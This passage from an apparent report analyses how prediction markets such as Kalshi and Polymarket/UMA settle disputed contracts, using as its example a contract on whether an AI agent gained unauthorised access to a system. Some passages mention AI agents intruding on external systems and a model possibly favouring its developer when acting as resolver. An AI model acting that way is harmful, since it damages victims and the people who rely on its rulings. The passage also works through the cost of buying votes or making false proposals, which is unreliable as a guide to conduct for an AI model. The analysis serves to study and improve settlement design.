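Kalshi (2025) sets out the next step in its January 2025 rulebook, parts of which it has since amended. Before paying anyone, Kalshi may send an outcome to its Outcome Review Committee. At least two of the three members must be public directors, meaning board members who, within the past year, have not worked for Kalshi, traded on it, or received more than $100,000 a year from it for legal, accounting or consulting services. The committee has 24 hours to rule. Its decision is final, even against the board, whose view normally prevails over a committee's.

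### What a trader can appeal

Only Kalshi can start the committee's review. The rulebook gives traders a right of appeal when the exchange punishes them, but not when it rules against their bet.

| Decision | Who makes it | Appeal under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary outcome | Kalshi's staff | None, though Kalshi may call in the committee before settlement |
| An outcome under review | Outcome Review Committee | None |
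| The payout when nobody can determine the outcome | Kalshi or the committee | None |
| A new settlement source or expiration date | Kalshi | None |
| A fine or suspension | Disciplinary Panel | To the Appeals Committee within 15 days, then possibly to the CFTC within 30 days |
| A claim against another trader | Arbitrators | None within Kalshi |

The arbitration scheme is little help to someone who thinks Kalshi ruled wrongly, because it covers claims between traders or their brokers, not claims against the exchange. A losing buyer of the sample contract would have to bring a claim against a seller who had merely accepted the ruling, and pay a fee of $500 or $1,000 to start. If she lost, she would also owe the seller's legal costs. The scheme also excludes any dispute that needs essential witnesses outside Kalshi's jurisdiction, and the developer's engineers would usually be such witnesses.

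Traders can complain about a settlement decision, but the January 2025 rules do not entitle them to a hearing. MDF Law's *Kalshi Payout Disputes*, a page that advertises legal services, tells traders they can challenge a decision. Trading through a broker adds no further appeal. Underdog's *Settlement Issues & Disputes* tells the betting app's customers that Underdog does not reverse an exchange's rulings.

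Publicity has sometimes helped buyers get paid when the rules gave them no remedy. In January 2026 Kalshi wrongly graded several contracts on how many games American football teams would win. It refunded the stakes of people who had correctly bet that the San Francisco 49ers would win more than 10.5 games, but did not pay their winnings. Shepstone reports that Kalshi paid the full $1 per contract after press coverage of the mistake drew over a million views. A buyer with a complicated dispute about server logs would struggle to attract that much attention.

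The law firm Steptoe advises exchanges to add arbitration clauses that require each user to bring a claim alone. Traders could then take a dispute with the exchange to arbitration, but those with small losses could not share the cost of a technical expert through a class action.

### Rulings on a single word

One Kalshi market asked whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call in January 2026. The executive said "Warner Brothers", and Kalshi settled the contract as No. Such a literal reading is easy to apply, but a trader who forecast the conversation correctly can still lose. Staff who read contracts this literally might also decide that a developer who admits to an "unintended interaction with an external system" has not admitted to unauthorised access. The rewritten sample contract reduces that risk by describing how the agent must gain access.

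In January 2026, after US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, Kalshi opened another market, "Who will officially lead Venezuela on June 1?" For months most traders favoured Delcy Rodríguez, the interim president. On 15 April Kalshi announced that Maduro, then in jail in New York, would win if the contracts expired that day. Kalshi said Venezuelan state institutions still recognised him as "constitutional president". His contracts surged and hers crashed, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint.

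Kalshi and Polymarket reached different results on whether the rapper Cardi B performed at the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026. Traders exchanged $47.3 million on Kalshi's halftime market and more than $10 million on Polymarket's, although these totals include bets on other performers. Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics without a microphone. Kalshi's terms excluded dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument. Polymarket's terms relied partly on a consensus of credible reporting, and most major outlets said she had performed.

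After Cardi B's halftime show appearance, Polymarket paid Yes holders $1. X107.5's *Cardi B Halftime Show Appearance Sparks Legal Battle Over Prediction Settlements* (2026) quotes a Kalshi spokesperson as saying it was unclear whether she had been "singing". Kalshi therefore chose neither answer and paid something to each side.

Both companies had watched the same broadcast, so they disagreed because of their terms and their judgement. Two exchanges could disagree about an AI intrusion for the same reason, and also because one had seen evidence that the other had not. Anyone who hedges across exchanges can lose money this way. Suppose a trader buys Yes on one exchange for 26 cents and No on the other for 70, expecting to collect $1 whatever happens. If the exchanges settled as Kalshi and Polymarket did, he would get back only 26 of the 96 cents he paid.

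### Who gains from a last-price settlement

Kalshi's rules allow it to pay out at the last traded price when nobody can determine the outcome. Under this rule, Yes holders in the Cardi B market received 26 cents per contract and No holders received 74. No holders were overpaid by 74 cents per contract if she did perform, and Yes holders by 26 cents if she did not. A trader who had bought Yes at 10 cents made 16 cents, while one who had paid 60 lost 34.

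One Yes holder complained to the CFTC and sought about $3,700, which equals the missing 74 cents on 5,000 contracts.

A last-price rule also rewards manipulation. If traders expect it to apply, someone who owns 100,000 Yes contracts can raise the value of the whole position by $4,000 by buying a few more at 30 cents instead of 26. As a safeguard, Kalshi's rules allow the committee to set a different split if Kalshi considers the last price unfair.

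In another market, on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office, Kalshi used a clause in the contract to settle at the price from before his death. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports about $21.7 million in trading before Kalshi halted the market on 28 February 2026. A summary by the news aggregator Particle, *Kalshi Sets Pre-Death Payout Rule After Khamenei Bet Dispute*, says the exchange used prices from one minute before the strikes on Iran and paid $2.2 million to address complaints.

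The clause favoured holders of No, who would have received nothing if his death had counted as leaving office. Anyone who bought Yes at a higher price after the strikes lost the difference, before any compensation. In March Kalshi moved to extend the approach to other contracts about a named person. Prediction Desk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print* notes that decisions under the new rule are also final.

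### The argument over clarifications

Kalshi's announcement about Venezuela was a clarification. The company says it rarely needs to issue one and does so only to keep a market clear and consistent for all traders. Polymarket says clarifications help it resolve contracts according to their stated terms and intended meaning. Critics say an exchange changes the bet when it reinterprets a contract people have already bought. Todd Snyder, an investment banker and former New York gaming commissioner, called a market whose terms traders cannot rely on "a rigged casino".

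The exchanges have a point, because the word "officially" would have been ambiguous even if Kalshi had said nothing. Its announcement gave traders 47 days to adjust, and without it they would have learned how Kalshi read the word only on 1 June. But holders of Rodríguez contracts had already bought them under ambiguous wording that Kalshi wrote.

How the clarification came about is harder to defend. On 16 March a user of Kalshi's online forum wrote about finding "a serious mispricing opportunity", and the next day pointed out the ambiguity to a member of Kalshi's team. The clarification followed 29 days later. Kalshi says traders cannot exploit their own reports, because they cannot predict what a clarification will contain.

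A trader can profit from requesting a clarification without being certain how Kalshi will rule. Suppose Maduro contracts cost 10 cents, and a clarification has a 30% chance of sending them to 90 cents and otherwise makes them worthless. Once Kalshi decides to rule, each contract is worth 27 cents on average. A trader who bought at 10 cents therefore profits, on average, by prompting a ruling that might not otherwise have come. Kalshi could remove much of this advantage by publishing questions as soon as it receives them and promising answers within a few days.

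The exchange can do more than clarify a contract. If a settlement source becomes unavailable or unreliable, Kalshi may name a new one and change the contract's specifications after trading has started. It can also adopt emergency rules without asking the CFTC first. Kalshi used that power in its *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025) to amend election contracts it had already certified.

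### The exchange's own interests

The exchange earns its trading fees whichever side wins, and with full collateral it does not have to cover a loser's debt, so it is unlikely to have a simple preference for Yes or No. But it gains from listing novel contracts quickly, and Mint reports that Kalshi and Polymarket each list hundreds a month. It may also care more about keeping a trader who places large orders every day than about keeping a company that buys protection once a year.

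Shepstone reports that the Massachusetts Attorney General, in a case against Kalshi, argued that the exchange "writes the rules for the contract, determines the basis for settlement" and does not act as an independent intermediary.

Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook creates another conflict of interest by permitting a sister company, with the same owner and some shared directors, to trade on the exchange for profit. The rules require separate offices and systems, and deny the sister company private information about settlement. Even so, Kalshi's staff may rule on a market in which their parent company has money at stake. An exchange that listed the sample contract could avoid this conflict by barring its affiliates from that market.

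Regulation is a check on exchanges' decisions, but it works better on general rules than on single results. Steptoe notes that after the Cardi B complaint, the CFTC stressed that exchanges operate under their own rulebooks, which the agency does not write. But in the Michigan case, the CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) blocked Kalshi's emergency rule to liquidate the trades. According to InGame, the commission reasoned that "certainty in contracting is a necessary component of a functioning market". The same principle counts against late clarifications, although the order dealt only with cancelling trades.

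These disputes are not enough to estimate how often Kalshi gets an outcome wrong. Shepstone lists five incidents, all of which attracted attention, and omits errors that nobody publicised. Staff probably do well on sports and economic data, where an official source publishes a number. But that is little evidence of how well they would settle contracts whose settlement source may refuse to publish anything.

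### What the CFTC expects

On 12 March 2026 the CFTC asked the public more than 150 questions about prediction markets. According to Free Writings' *CFTC Issues Request for Comment and Staff Advisory on Prediction Markets* (2026), the agency wanted to know what to consider in an exchange's rules on resolution, including procedures for disagreements about whether an event had occurred. Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* puts the number of comments at about 3,500.

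In letter 26-08, an advisory issued the same day, staff also warn exchanges against filing overly broad templates. O'Boyle (2026) quotes the passage on settlement in *Sports Contracts ‘Based On Actions of Single Individual’ May Be Manipulation Risk*. If a template can produce many different contracts, staff expect the filing to explain how each variation will settle, name the specific data sources, and assess their "reliability, objectivity, and manipulation resistance". The letter is staff guidance, not a new regulation.

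If the sample contract became a template with a blank for the developer's name, it would need a separate assessment for each developer, since some may not publish incident reports. The same criteria support ranking a developer's admission above its denial.

No rule on traders' disputes has followed. The CFTC has since finalised rules on public-interest reviews and trading data, but neither covers a complaint that an exchange ruled wrongly. Its June proposal named "settlement ambiguity" as a possible reason to prohibit a contract, and under the final rule, threats to the integrity of settlement weigh against a contract. An exchange could therefore lose the right to list a badly drafted contract, but a trader who lost money on it would still have no appeal.

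Based on the June proposal, the law firm Cahill expected the CFTC to reject almost any contract tied to conduct that federal law makes illegal. That would be a bigger obstacle for the sample contract, because computer intrusion usually violates federal law.

### How staff would settle the sample contract

Kalshi's staff could establish some of the facts in the rewritten terms with ordinary research.

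| Fact | What staff could do alone | When they need technical help |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence was public by 30 September | Check dated statements and archived pages | Rarely |
| Two news organisations had separate sources | Compare the reports and question the editors | Rarely |
| The victim gave no permission beforehand | Read its statement and any contract with the developer | When permission depends on how the victim configured its systems |
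| First access fell within the event window | Accept a date that both parties confirm | When someone must reconstruct the date from logs |
| The developer, or someone working for it, operated the agent | Accept the developer's admission | When the developer denies it |
| The agent used a credential nobody had issued to it, or got round a technical control | Accept a detailed official account | In most other cases |

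In the Medicare case, the exchange's staff could have ruled without an expert by relying on the Australian prime minister's public account. For the posts on the German wiki, they would have had to find out whether anyone could edit the site.

The committee's 24-hour limit is far too short for an investigation. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack 44 days after the attack ended. Kalshi decides when the 24 hours begin, so it could commission an expert report before opening the review. But it could not force the developer to hand over logs, because its disciplinary investigators can compel evidence from traders but not from a developer that stays out of the market.

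If the contract named Anthropic, Harrison would be checking a ruling about the developer of the model it runs on. There is no evidence that this would bias the answer, but the losing side would have an obvious complaint. Kalshi could use another developer's model for that check or have people do it.

The exchange's standard wording also fits the sample contract poorly. Under one Kalshi contract, the exchange may set an earlier expiration date if the source announces that it will not release the data. If a developer named as a source announced in April that it would publish nothing about its agents, Kalshi could end the contract months before the reporting period was over. Another Kalshi contract normally settles by the day after expiration, which leaves no time for the 30-day wait before a Yes. The sample contract would have to replace both provisions. One benefit of naming the developer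 as a source is that Kalshi's rules bar a source's employees from trading the contract.

The terms should also state that Kalshi's power to settle at the last price does not apply when the evidence is merely insufficient. Suppose a credible accusation remains unproved on 30 September and the contract last traded at 40 cents. Under the rewritten terms, buyers receive nothing. But if Kalshi declared the outcome impossible to determine, it could pay them $400,000.

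## When token holders vote on the outcome

Polymarket's global exchange leaves the final decision on disputed outcomes to UMA, a blockchain protocol. UMA accepts a proposed outcome unless someone stakes money to dispute it, a procedure called an optimistic oracle. If disputes continue, holders of UMA's digital token vote. The exchange's staff no longer rule on the outcome, but the voters can own the contracts they rule on and have no special access to evidence.

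### From proposal to vote

The rules in Polymarket's *Resolution* take a disputed market through several stages.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Someone names the outcome and posts a bond, typically $750 | |
| Challenge period | Anyone can dispute the proposal by posting an equal bond; without a dispute, the outcome stands | 2 hours |
| Second proposal | After a dispute, someone proposes an outcome again; another dispute sends the question to a vote | 2 hours |
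| Debate | Traders and voters post evidence in UMA's online forum | 24 to 48 hours |
| Secret vote | Each voter publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the vote without revealing it | 24 hours |
| Reveal | Voters disclose their votes | 24 hours |

A disputed market takes four to six days to settle. UMA's *FAQs* explain that votes count in proportion to the tokens each voter has staked. An outcome wins if 65% of all staked tokens support it and at least 5 million tokens take part. Otherwise the question goes to another round. UMA's *DVM 2.0*, which describes the voting system launched in 2023, adds that voters can delete a question after four failed rounds.

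Anyone who votes for a losing outcome or misses a vote loses 0.1% of their stake, and the majority voters share the forfeited amount. Staked tokens earn about 17% a year, so one penalty cancels roughly two days of rewards.

Voters can also rule that a proposal came too early. If Polymarket listed the rewritten sample contract, someone who proposed No in April should lose the bond, because the reporting period runs until 30 September.

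According to Polymarket's page, anyone can propose an outcome, but UMA describes a default list of approved proposers for Polymarket's questions. To join it, a proposer needs at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%. Anyone can still dispute a proposed outcome. The procedure may also become shorter. OpenZeppelin, a firm that audits blockchain code, describes a newer UMA contract with a Polymarket integration in which a question goes straight to the vote after one dispute.

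### When a dispute pays

A disputer who wins gets her $750 back plus half of the proposer's bond, or $375. If she loses, she forfeits $750. Let *q* be her chance of winning. With no other stake in the market, she breaks even when

375*q* = 750(1 − *q*),

which gives *q* = 2/3. A bystander who thinks a proposal is 60% likely to be wrong would lose $75 on average by disputing it.

The calculation changes if she owns contracts that the proposal would make worthless. With *N* such contracts, each paying $1 if she wins, she should dispute whenever

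*q* > 750 / (*N* + 1,125).

A 6.7% chance is enough for 10,000 contracts, and a 0.15% chance is enough for 500,000. Someone must post a bond for each of the two disputes that lead to a vote, but that makes little difference to a trader with so much to lose. The bond therefore discourages disinterested experts more than it discourages large traders with weak cases. The Defiant (2026), a cryptocurrency news site, counted more than 1,150 disputed Polymarket markets in 2026 by early June, more than in all of 2025. Growth in the number of markets may explain part of the increase.

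The same arithmetic applies to a false proposal that nobody notices. A trader with 500,000 worthless contracts could propose the outcome that pays him and hope that nobody disputes it for two hours. With a 0.15% chance of success, he would break even on the $750 he risks. The list of approved proposers makes this harder, but he could qualify with a few correct proposals on easy questions.

### What it costs to turn a vote

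A trader who holds *N* contracts, bought at a price of *b* dollars each, gains *N*(1 − *b*) if the vote goes her way. Buying a false outcome pays if

*N*(1 − *b*) > *C*,

where *C* is the full cost of securing enough votes. Suppose the sample contract's event window passes without any sign of an intrusion, and an attacker buys 500,000 Yes contracts at 5 cents. She pays $25,000. If she turns the vote, she collects $500,000 and gains $475,000.

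Her cost is lower than the price of the tokens she needs, because she can sell them afterwards. If voters have staked 20 million tokens worth $1 each, buying 65% of these from them would take $13 million, and her attack would be profitable if the tokens lost less than 3.7% of their value before she sold them. If she instead bought tokens that nobody had staked, her own stake would enlarge the total, so she would need about 37 million tokens to hold 65% of it. A 1.3% fall in their value would then wipe out her gain.

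UMA's main defence is that a corrupt ruling would destroy confidence in the token. Voters must wait a week to withdraw their stakes, so an attacker could not sell before the price fell. If the tokens halved in value, she would lose $6.5 million to gain $475,000. An outsider is therefore unlikely to buy a majority just to win one contract of this size.

The defence weakens when several contracts are open to attack at once, because a single voting round can cover many questions and the attacker needs to buy her tokens only once. On the same assumptions, changing the results of 28 votes worth $475,000 each would bring in $13.3 million, enough to pay for the tokens even if they became worthless. UMA recognises this problem in an older page, which compares the price of a majority with all the collateral that depends on the votes and concludes that the token's value must rise as that collateral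 grows.

Existing holders can vote for their own bets without buying more tokens, and the token's price may hardly move if the question is ambiguous enough to make either answer look honest, as it would be in a dispute about the meaning of "unauthorised access". A developer might also value a No for reasons unrelated to the contract, such as an approaching share sale, so the $475,000 could understate what someone would pay for votes.

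The penalty for wrong votes does little to stop this. Suppose a voter has 10,000 tokens worth $1 each, and contracts that pay him $10,000 only if the false outcome wins. A losing vote costs him $10, so voting falsely is profitable on average if his vote has more than a 0.1% chance of deciding the result. UMA acknowledges that these penalties are small and relies mainly on the threat to the token's value.

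UMA's voting rules count only staked tokens, so unless every holder stakes, an attacker would need less than the 65% of all UMA tokens stated in its FAQs. Anyone with more than 35% of staked tokens can also prevent any outcome from reaching the 65% threshold.

A *Wall Street Journal* investigation published in May 2026, summarised by the digital-asset company Galaxy (2026), found that the ten largest wallets already cast more than half of the votes in most disputed Polymarket markets. It linked at least 60% of active voters to live Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. A court would not accept a juror with such a conflict of interest, although the conflict doesn't prove that anyone voted dishonestly.

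### Minerals and a suit

In March 2025, UMA's voters chose Yes for a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April, but the two governments did not sign their deal until 30 April. According to press reports at the time, one holder cast about 5 million tokens, a quarter of the vote, through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its clarification but paid no refunds, because it did not consider this a market failure.

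The evidence suggests that the result was wrong and that one token holder cast a quarter of the vote. Traders also accused the holder of voting to protect bets, but this remains an allegation. The holder could not have produced a majority alone, so others must also have voted Yes, whether because they believed it was correct or because they expected it to win.

On 8 May 2025 UMA announced that it had raised its voting threshold from a simple majority to 65%. It also began showing Polymarket's clarifications inside the voting app. The higher threshold makes it harder for a single holder to impose an outcome, but easier to block one. Someone with 25% of staked tokens would need allies with another 40% to impose an outcome, but just over 10% to block one.

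The next large dispute was over the meaning of "suit". *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. It drew more than $200 million in trading. At a NATO summit he wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it lacked a tie or that the pieces did not match. Disputers challenged proposals to settle the contract as Yes and as No, and the token holders' vote settled it as No.

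Traders again accused large holders of controlling the result. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied that anyone had manipulated it. In this case it is uncertain whether the result was even wrong. People who had seen the same photographs disagreed about what to call the clothes, so more evidence could not have helped the voters.

A similar argument arose in June 2026 over a $345 million market on peace with Iran. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported that an interim agreement might not have met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace. A month later, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's resolution process is open to manipulation.

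### The Strategy bitcoin sale

Polymarket listed a series of contracts on Strategy, a company known for buying and holding bitcoin. Each contract paid if Strategy sold any bitcoin by 11:59 p.m. New York time on a given date, and only the dates differed. The main settlement sources were information from the company and blockchain data, with a consensus of credible reporting as a fallback. The terms did not require anyone to announce the sale by the deadline.

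On 1 June 2026 Strategy (2026) disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May for $2.5 million. The sale was 0.0038% of its holdings, but the contract covered any sale. Polymarket keeps disputed markets open, so people could still buy contracts with a 31 May deadline. Galaxy reports that the price of Yes jumped from 10 cents to about 80, and that one trader bought roughly 700,000 contracts at around 76 cents. The trader risked about $532,000 to gain $168,000.

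At 1 p.m., Polymarket stated in a clarification that nobody had confirmed a sale within the market's period and that "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price of Yes shares fell below 1 cent within seconds.

Traders disputed two proposals to settle the question as No, which sent it to a vote of UMA token holders. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), No won 98.6% of the voting power on 3 June. The contracts with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December settled as Yes without a dispute, based on the same filing.

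Mint reports that 1,838 accounts had bet a total of $3.8 million on a sale by 31 May. Hunter Guo, a 20-year-old student in London, lost $35,000. The Block reports that another trader, who posts on X under a pseudonym, claimed a loss of $500,000. Some large Yes holders accused Polymarket of waiting for the filing so that better-informed traders could sell to people reacting to the news, but offered no proof of that motive.

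Experienced traders defended the ruling by pointing to earlier cases in which Polymarket had refused to consider information released after a deadline. They also argued that contracts might never settle if late evidence counted. That risk is a reason to set a reporting period, but not a reason to end it when the event window ends. The precedents were of little use to newcomers such as Guo, who had read only the contract's terms.

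Galaxy called the clarification a retroactive rule change. The company had an interest in that conclusion because it owned Yes contracts, but the published terms support its view. Under Polymarket's rules, a clarification cannot change a question's fundamental intent, and UMA's voters should consider clarifications. Galaxy adds that the voters treat clarifications as binding and have never overturned one.

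A vote of 98.6% may therefore be weak evidence of what the voters thought. Someone who believed that Yes was correct, but expected the others to follow the clarification, would lose 0.1% of her stake by voting for Yes. LeoDex's *Polymarket splits Strategy bitcoin contracts on May vs. June disclosure timing*, a secondary account, reports that the four largest No voters had more than 25 times the weight of the whole Yes side. Most of the remaining votes must have been for No as well, which suggests that voters generally deferred to Polymarket rather than that a few wallets controlled the result.

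Galaxy recommends that exchanges set the standard of evidence before trading starts and bar voters from ruling on markets in which they hold a position. The first proposal is practical, but the second is hard to enforce because voters can keep their contracts and tokens in separate wallets.

### Language models as resolvers

A language model has no tokens or bets, and it can read a set of press reports for less than a cent. Two studies from 2026 tested whether models could replace or assist human resolvers. Wen and colleagues studied Polymarket disputes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) used ordinary questions from Kalshi, most of which an official source can answer.

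| | Wen and colleagues | Kota |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 259 disputed Polymarket markets | 1,189 Kalshi questions, not chosen for disputes |
| Models | DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen Max, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of GPT-4o | A GPT model, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B |
| Evidence | Models searched the web, with instructions to use only material from before the decision | Every model received the same articles, up to ten per question, dated no later than a day after resolution |
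| Standard of comparison | Polymarket's final outcome | Kalshi's outcome |
| Agreement, single models | 71% to 90% | 81% to 82% |

Surprisingly, models did better on disputed markets than on ordinary ones. One likely reason is that many disputes are about timing. UMA gives the example of proposing the winner of the Super Bowl five minutes before the game ends. A model that reads the news later can easily answer the question. Wen and colleagues also relied on instructions to keep out later information, so a model may have found the published result while searching. Kota instead filtered the evidence by date.

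Wen and colleagues also asked four models to predict from a contract's wording and dates whether traders would dispute it. Half the markets in the test set had been disputed, so guessing would have scored 50%, and the models were right 40% to 57% of the time. Checking the wording before a contract is listed, as Kalshi's AI tool does, may catch obvious faults but is unlikely to identify most future disputes.

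Combining models helped only slightly. Kota's best method, a vote weighted by each model's stated confidence, reached 83.4% accuracy. The models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. If three models with 82% accuracy made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time.

Kota then let the models read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Accuracy was only 76%, which Kota attributes to confident but mistaken models persuading correct ones. The study's figures don't support that explanation. Of 88 revisions, 45 made a correct answer wrong and 43 made a wrong answer correct, a net loss of two correct answers out of more than 3,500. Most of the drop must have occurred before the models saw each other's answers, perhaps because the debate used different prompts.

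In two of the errors, the models answered No because they found no confirmation of the event. One question asked whether the S&P 500 share index had passed a certain level. It had, but the search returned only old forecasts, and all three models answered No. Another asked whether a law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The evidence suggested cuts of about $825 billion, but the models answered No because no article confirmed that the bill had become law. A hidden intrusion by an AI agent would leave a similar lack of evidence, and models that treat missing reports as a No would favour the sellers of contracts on such incidents.

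Accuracy also varied by subject. The weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies. It scored 60% on science and technology, although that category had just ten questions. Always answering No would have scored 59% across the whole set. Newer models would probably interpret the evidence better, but they would still lack evidence on events that nobody had written about.

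Models are more useful when they pass hard cases to people. In Kota's study, the three models agreed with high confidence on 563 questions, or 47% of the total, and all but 12 of those answers (97.9%) were correct. When the models split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. An exchange could settle the confident cases automatically and send the rest to human resolvers. Accuracy would probably be somewhat lower in practice, because Kota chose the confidence threshold using the same questions used to measure accuracy. Some confident answers would still be wrong, and those errors could affect contracts worth $1 million.

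### Does agreement with the vote measure truth?

Wen and colleagues scored each model by whether it matched Polymarket's outcome. In the Strategy market, a model would have counted as wrong if it answered Yes because the company had sold bitcoin in May, and as right if it followed the clarification. The score therefore measures how well a model predicts how Polymarket and its voters read a contract, which is not always the same as how well it finds out what happened.

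Even a small error rate in the official outcomes makes the score hard to interpret. Suppose a model agrees with the final outcome in 90% of disputed markets, and those outcomes are themselves correct in 95%. The model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 85%, if it repeats all the official errors, to 95%, if it avoids them. Some of the markets also never reached a token vote, because nobody challenged the second proposal. In a better test, independent experts would decide a sample of disputes without seeing the official result, and researchers would compare both the models and the voters with the experts' answers.

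### A model that judges its own developer

Kalshi's checking tool uses Claude, which Anthropic develops, so a contract on Anthropic would create a conflict of interest. The conflict is worse when a model makes the ruling itself. Neither study tested whether models favour their own developers. A model might do so, or it might be too harsh on its developer because it was trained against favouritism. The developer could also change the model before the ruling.

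The simplest rule is to exclude every model made by a company the contract names. An exchange should also fix the versions of the remaining models before trading starts and publish their prompts. It can test the models by swapping the developers' names in the evidence file. If a model's answer is Yes when the intruder's developer is listed as Google and No when it is listed as Anthropic, the exchange shouldn't use that model to settle the contract.

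Excluding the developer's model doesn't make the others independent of the developer, because they would still read its statements in the press, and Kota's results show that models from different companies share many errors. The exchange also needs an odd number of models after the exclusion. Kota's system resolves ties as No, so removing one of three judges would favor sellers whenever the other two disagreed.

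### Technical and secret evidence

UMA claims to settle real-world questions only when voters can independently check public, credible evidence. It lists confirmations of hacks among the suitable subjects, but an AI agent's intrusion usually leaves no public record, unlike a theft from a blockchain service, where the stolen money is publicly recorded.

Voters, like an exchange's staff, could probably settle the Medicare case from the official account. They would have more trouble deciding whether an agent guessed a password or used one its operator had supplied. They would have one or two days to debate server logs, and UMA's rules don't require voters to know how to read such logs. Voters can look for expert opinions in the forum, but UMA warns that some commenters may be trying to sway the vote for profit.

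Token voting fails when the evidence must stay secret. A developer can't safely show its logs to voters, because they may be anonymous and anyone can become one by buying tokens. If it showed the logs only to the largest holders, they could trade on what they saw. It could publish a redacted summary, but voters could not check what it had left out.

The voting rules also discourage people from using private knowledge. Suppose an engineer with 10,000 staked tokens has seen the logs and is 90% sure that an intrusion happened. The developer denies it, and she expects most voters to accept the denial. Voting Yes would probably cost her 10 tokens, while voting No would probably earn her a small reward. She could publish what she knows to change the other voters' minds, but she might lose her job or be sued.

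Token holders could still handle a narrower question, such as whether a named investigator has published a finding that an intrusion took place. Answering it requires reading rather than technical skill, and an obviously false vote would do more damage to the token's value. The investigator's judgement would then decide who gets the $1 million, and token holders would only confirm that it had been published.

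## When a panel of experts decides

If an investigator's finding decides who gets the $1 million, traders need to know beforehand who will investigate, who will pay the investigator and which records the investigator will see. The credit derivatives market has had standing panels for disputes since 2009. Cyber insurance provides two more examples, a newer panel and a long lawsuit, and the Hugging Face attack led to outside investigations of AI agents.

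### How banks and funds rule on defaults

A credit default swap works like insurance on a borrower's debt. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower suffers a "credit event", such as a bankruptcy or a missed payment. Thousands of swaps may name the same borrower, so whether a credit event has occurred must be decided the same way for all of them. According to ISDA (2026), the trade association for derivatives, the market introduced the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees so that one decision could settle every swap through an auction, and so that clearing houses could handle the trades.

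ISDA's *Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* (2023) give each of the five regional committees 15 voting seats. Eight go to the banks that trade the most swaps worldwide, two to other large banks in the region, and five to investment firms, some of them chosen by lot. Clearing houses join the discussions but have no vote.

Anyone who holds a relevant swap can raise a question, anonymously if they wish. To claim a credit event, they must supply public evidence, normally from two sources. One voting member, or two if the question is anonymous, must then agree within two business days to take it up. A clearing house can skip this step for borrowers whose swaps it clears.

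The committee normally votes within two business days of first meeting on the question. A ruling on a credit event needs at least 80% of those voting, or 12 votes on a full committee. If neither answer gets that many, the question goes to three outside reviewers, who are senior lawyers, judges, or professionals with at least ten years' experience. Nobody can join the pool of reviewers within three years of working for a committee member. Each reviewer picks one of the committee's competing answers, and two votes out of three decide. The review should take no more than 12 business days. Because it is only for deadlocks, a trader who loses by 12 votes to three cannot use it to appeal.

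These numbers still appear to be in force, since the official list of amendments, Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *DC Rules* (2025), shows no later change. But some seats are empty. DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026) names 11 voting members, eight banks and three funds, in four of the regions from 29 April. When two bank seats are empty, the rules also remove one fund at random from any committee that meets. Applied literally, this rule leaves eight banks and two funds. The banks would then hold exactly four-fifths of the votes, so they could settle a question without either fund.

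The committees' best-known dispute concerned Greece. On 1 March 2012, the committee for Europe unanimously found no credit event, although private creditors were about to lose more than half the face value of their bonds. Greece had not yet forced anyone to accept the losses, but critics questioned what purpose the swaps served. On 9 March, Greece used new legal powers to bind the creditors who had refused, and the committee unanimously ruled that a credit event had occurred. Both decisions fit the contract's wording, but the first looked bad because it came from firms that traded the swaps.

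Other cases have divided the members. GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* describes one about whether a government intervention at the Portuguese bank Novo Banco was a credit event. The committee could not reach 80% agreement, so the question went to outside reviewers. The article acknowledges that some people would have sent it to them from the start.

### Members with money at stake

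A member can abstain from a vote if it, or a company in its group, is the borrower in question. Otherwise it must vote, whatever swaps it holds. GlobalCapital's *Do Credit Event Decisions Need Conflict Of Interest Guidelines?* reported an early worry that funds with large positions would flood the committees with requests. ISDA's spokesman replied that public votes and the 12-vote threshold protected the process. Since 2016, members have also had to confirm that they have written policies for their committee work.

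In late 2023 ISDA commissioned the law firm Linklaters to review the system. Kramer Levin's *ISDA Opens Consultation on Credit Derivatives DC Review* (2024) says the reviewers heard mainly from people close to the market, including nine committee members, two clearing houses and five regulators. The consultation that followed listed conflicts of interest and the committees' composition, governance and lack of transparency as significant issues. The lawyer who led the review later called the conflicts "significant", according to IFR's *Regulators keen to make CDS panel 'completely independent'* (2025).

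The review cannot show whether those conflicts ever changed a result, because ISDA asked Linklaters not to examine the substance of any decision (*DC Review Report*, 2024).

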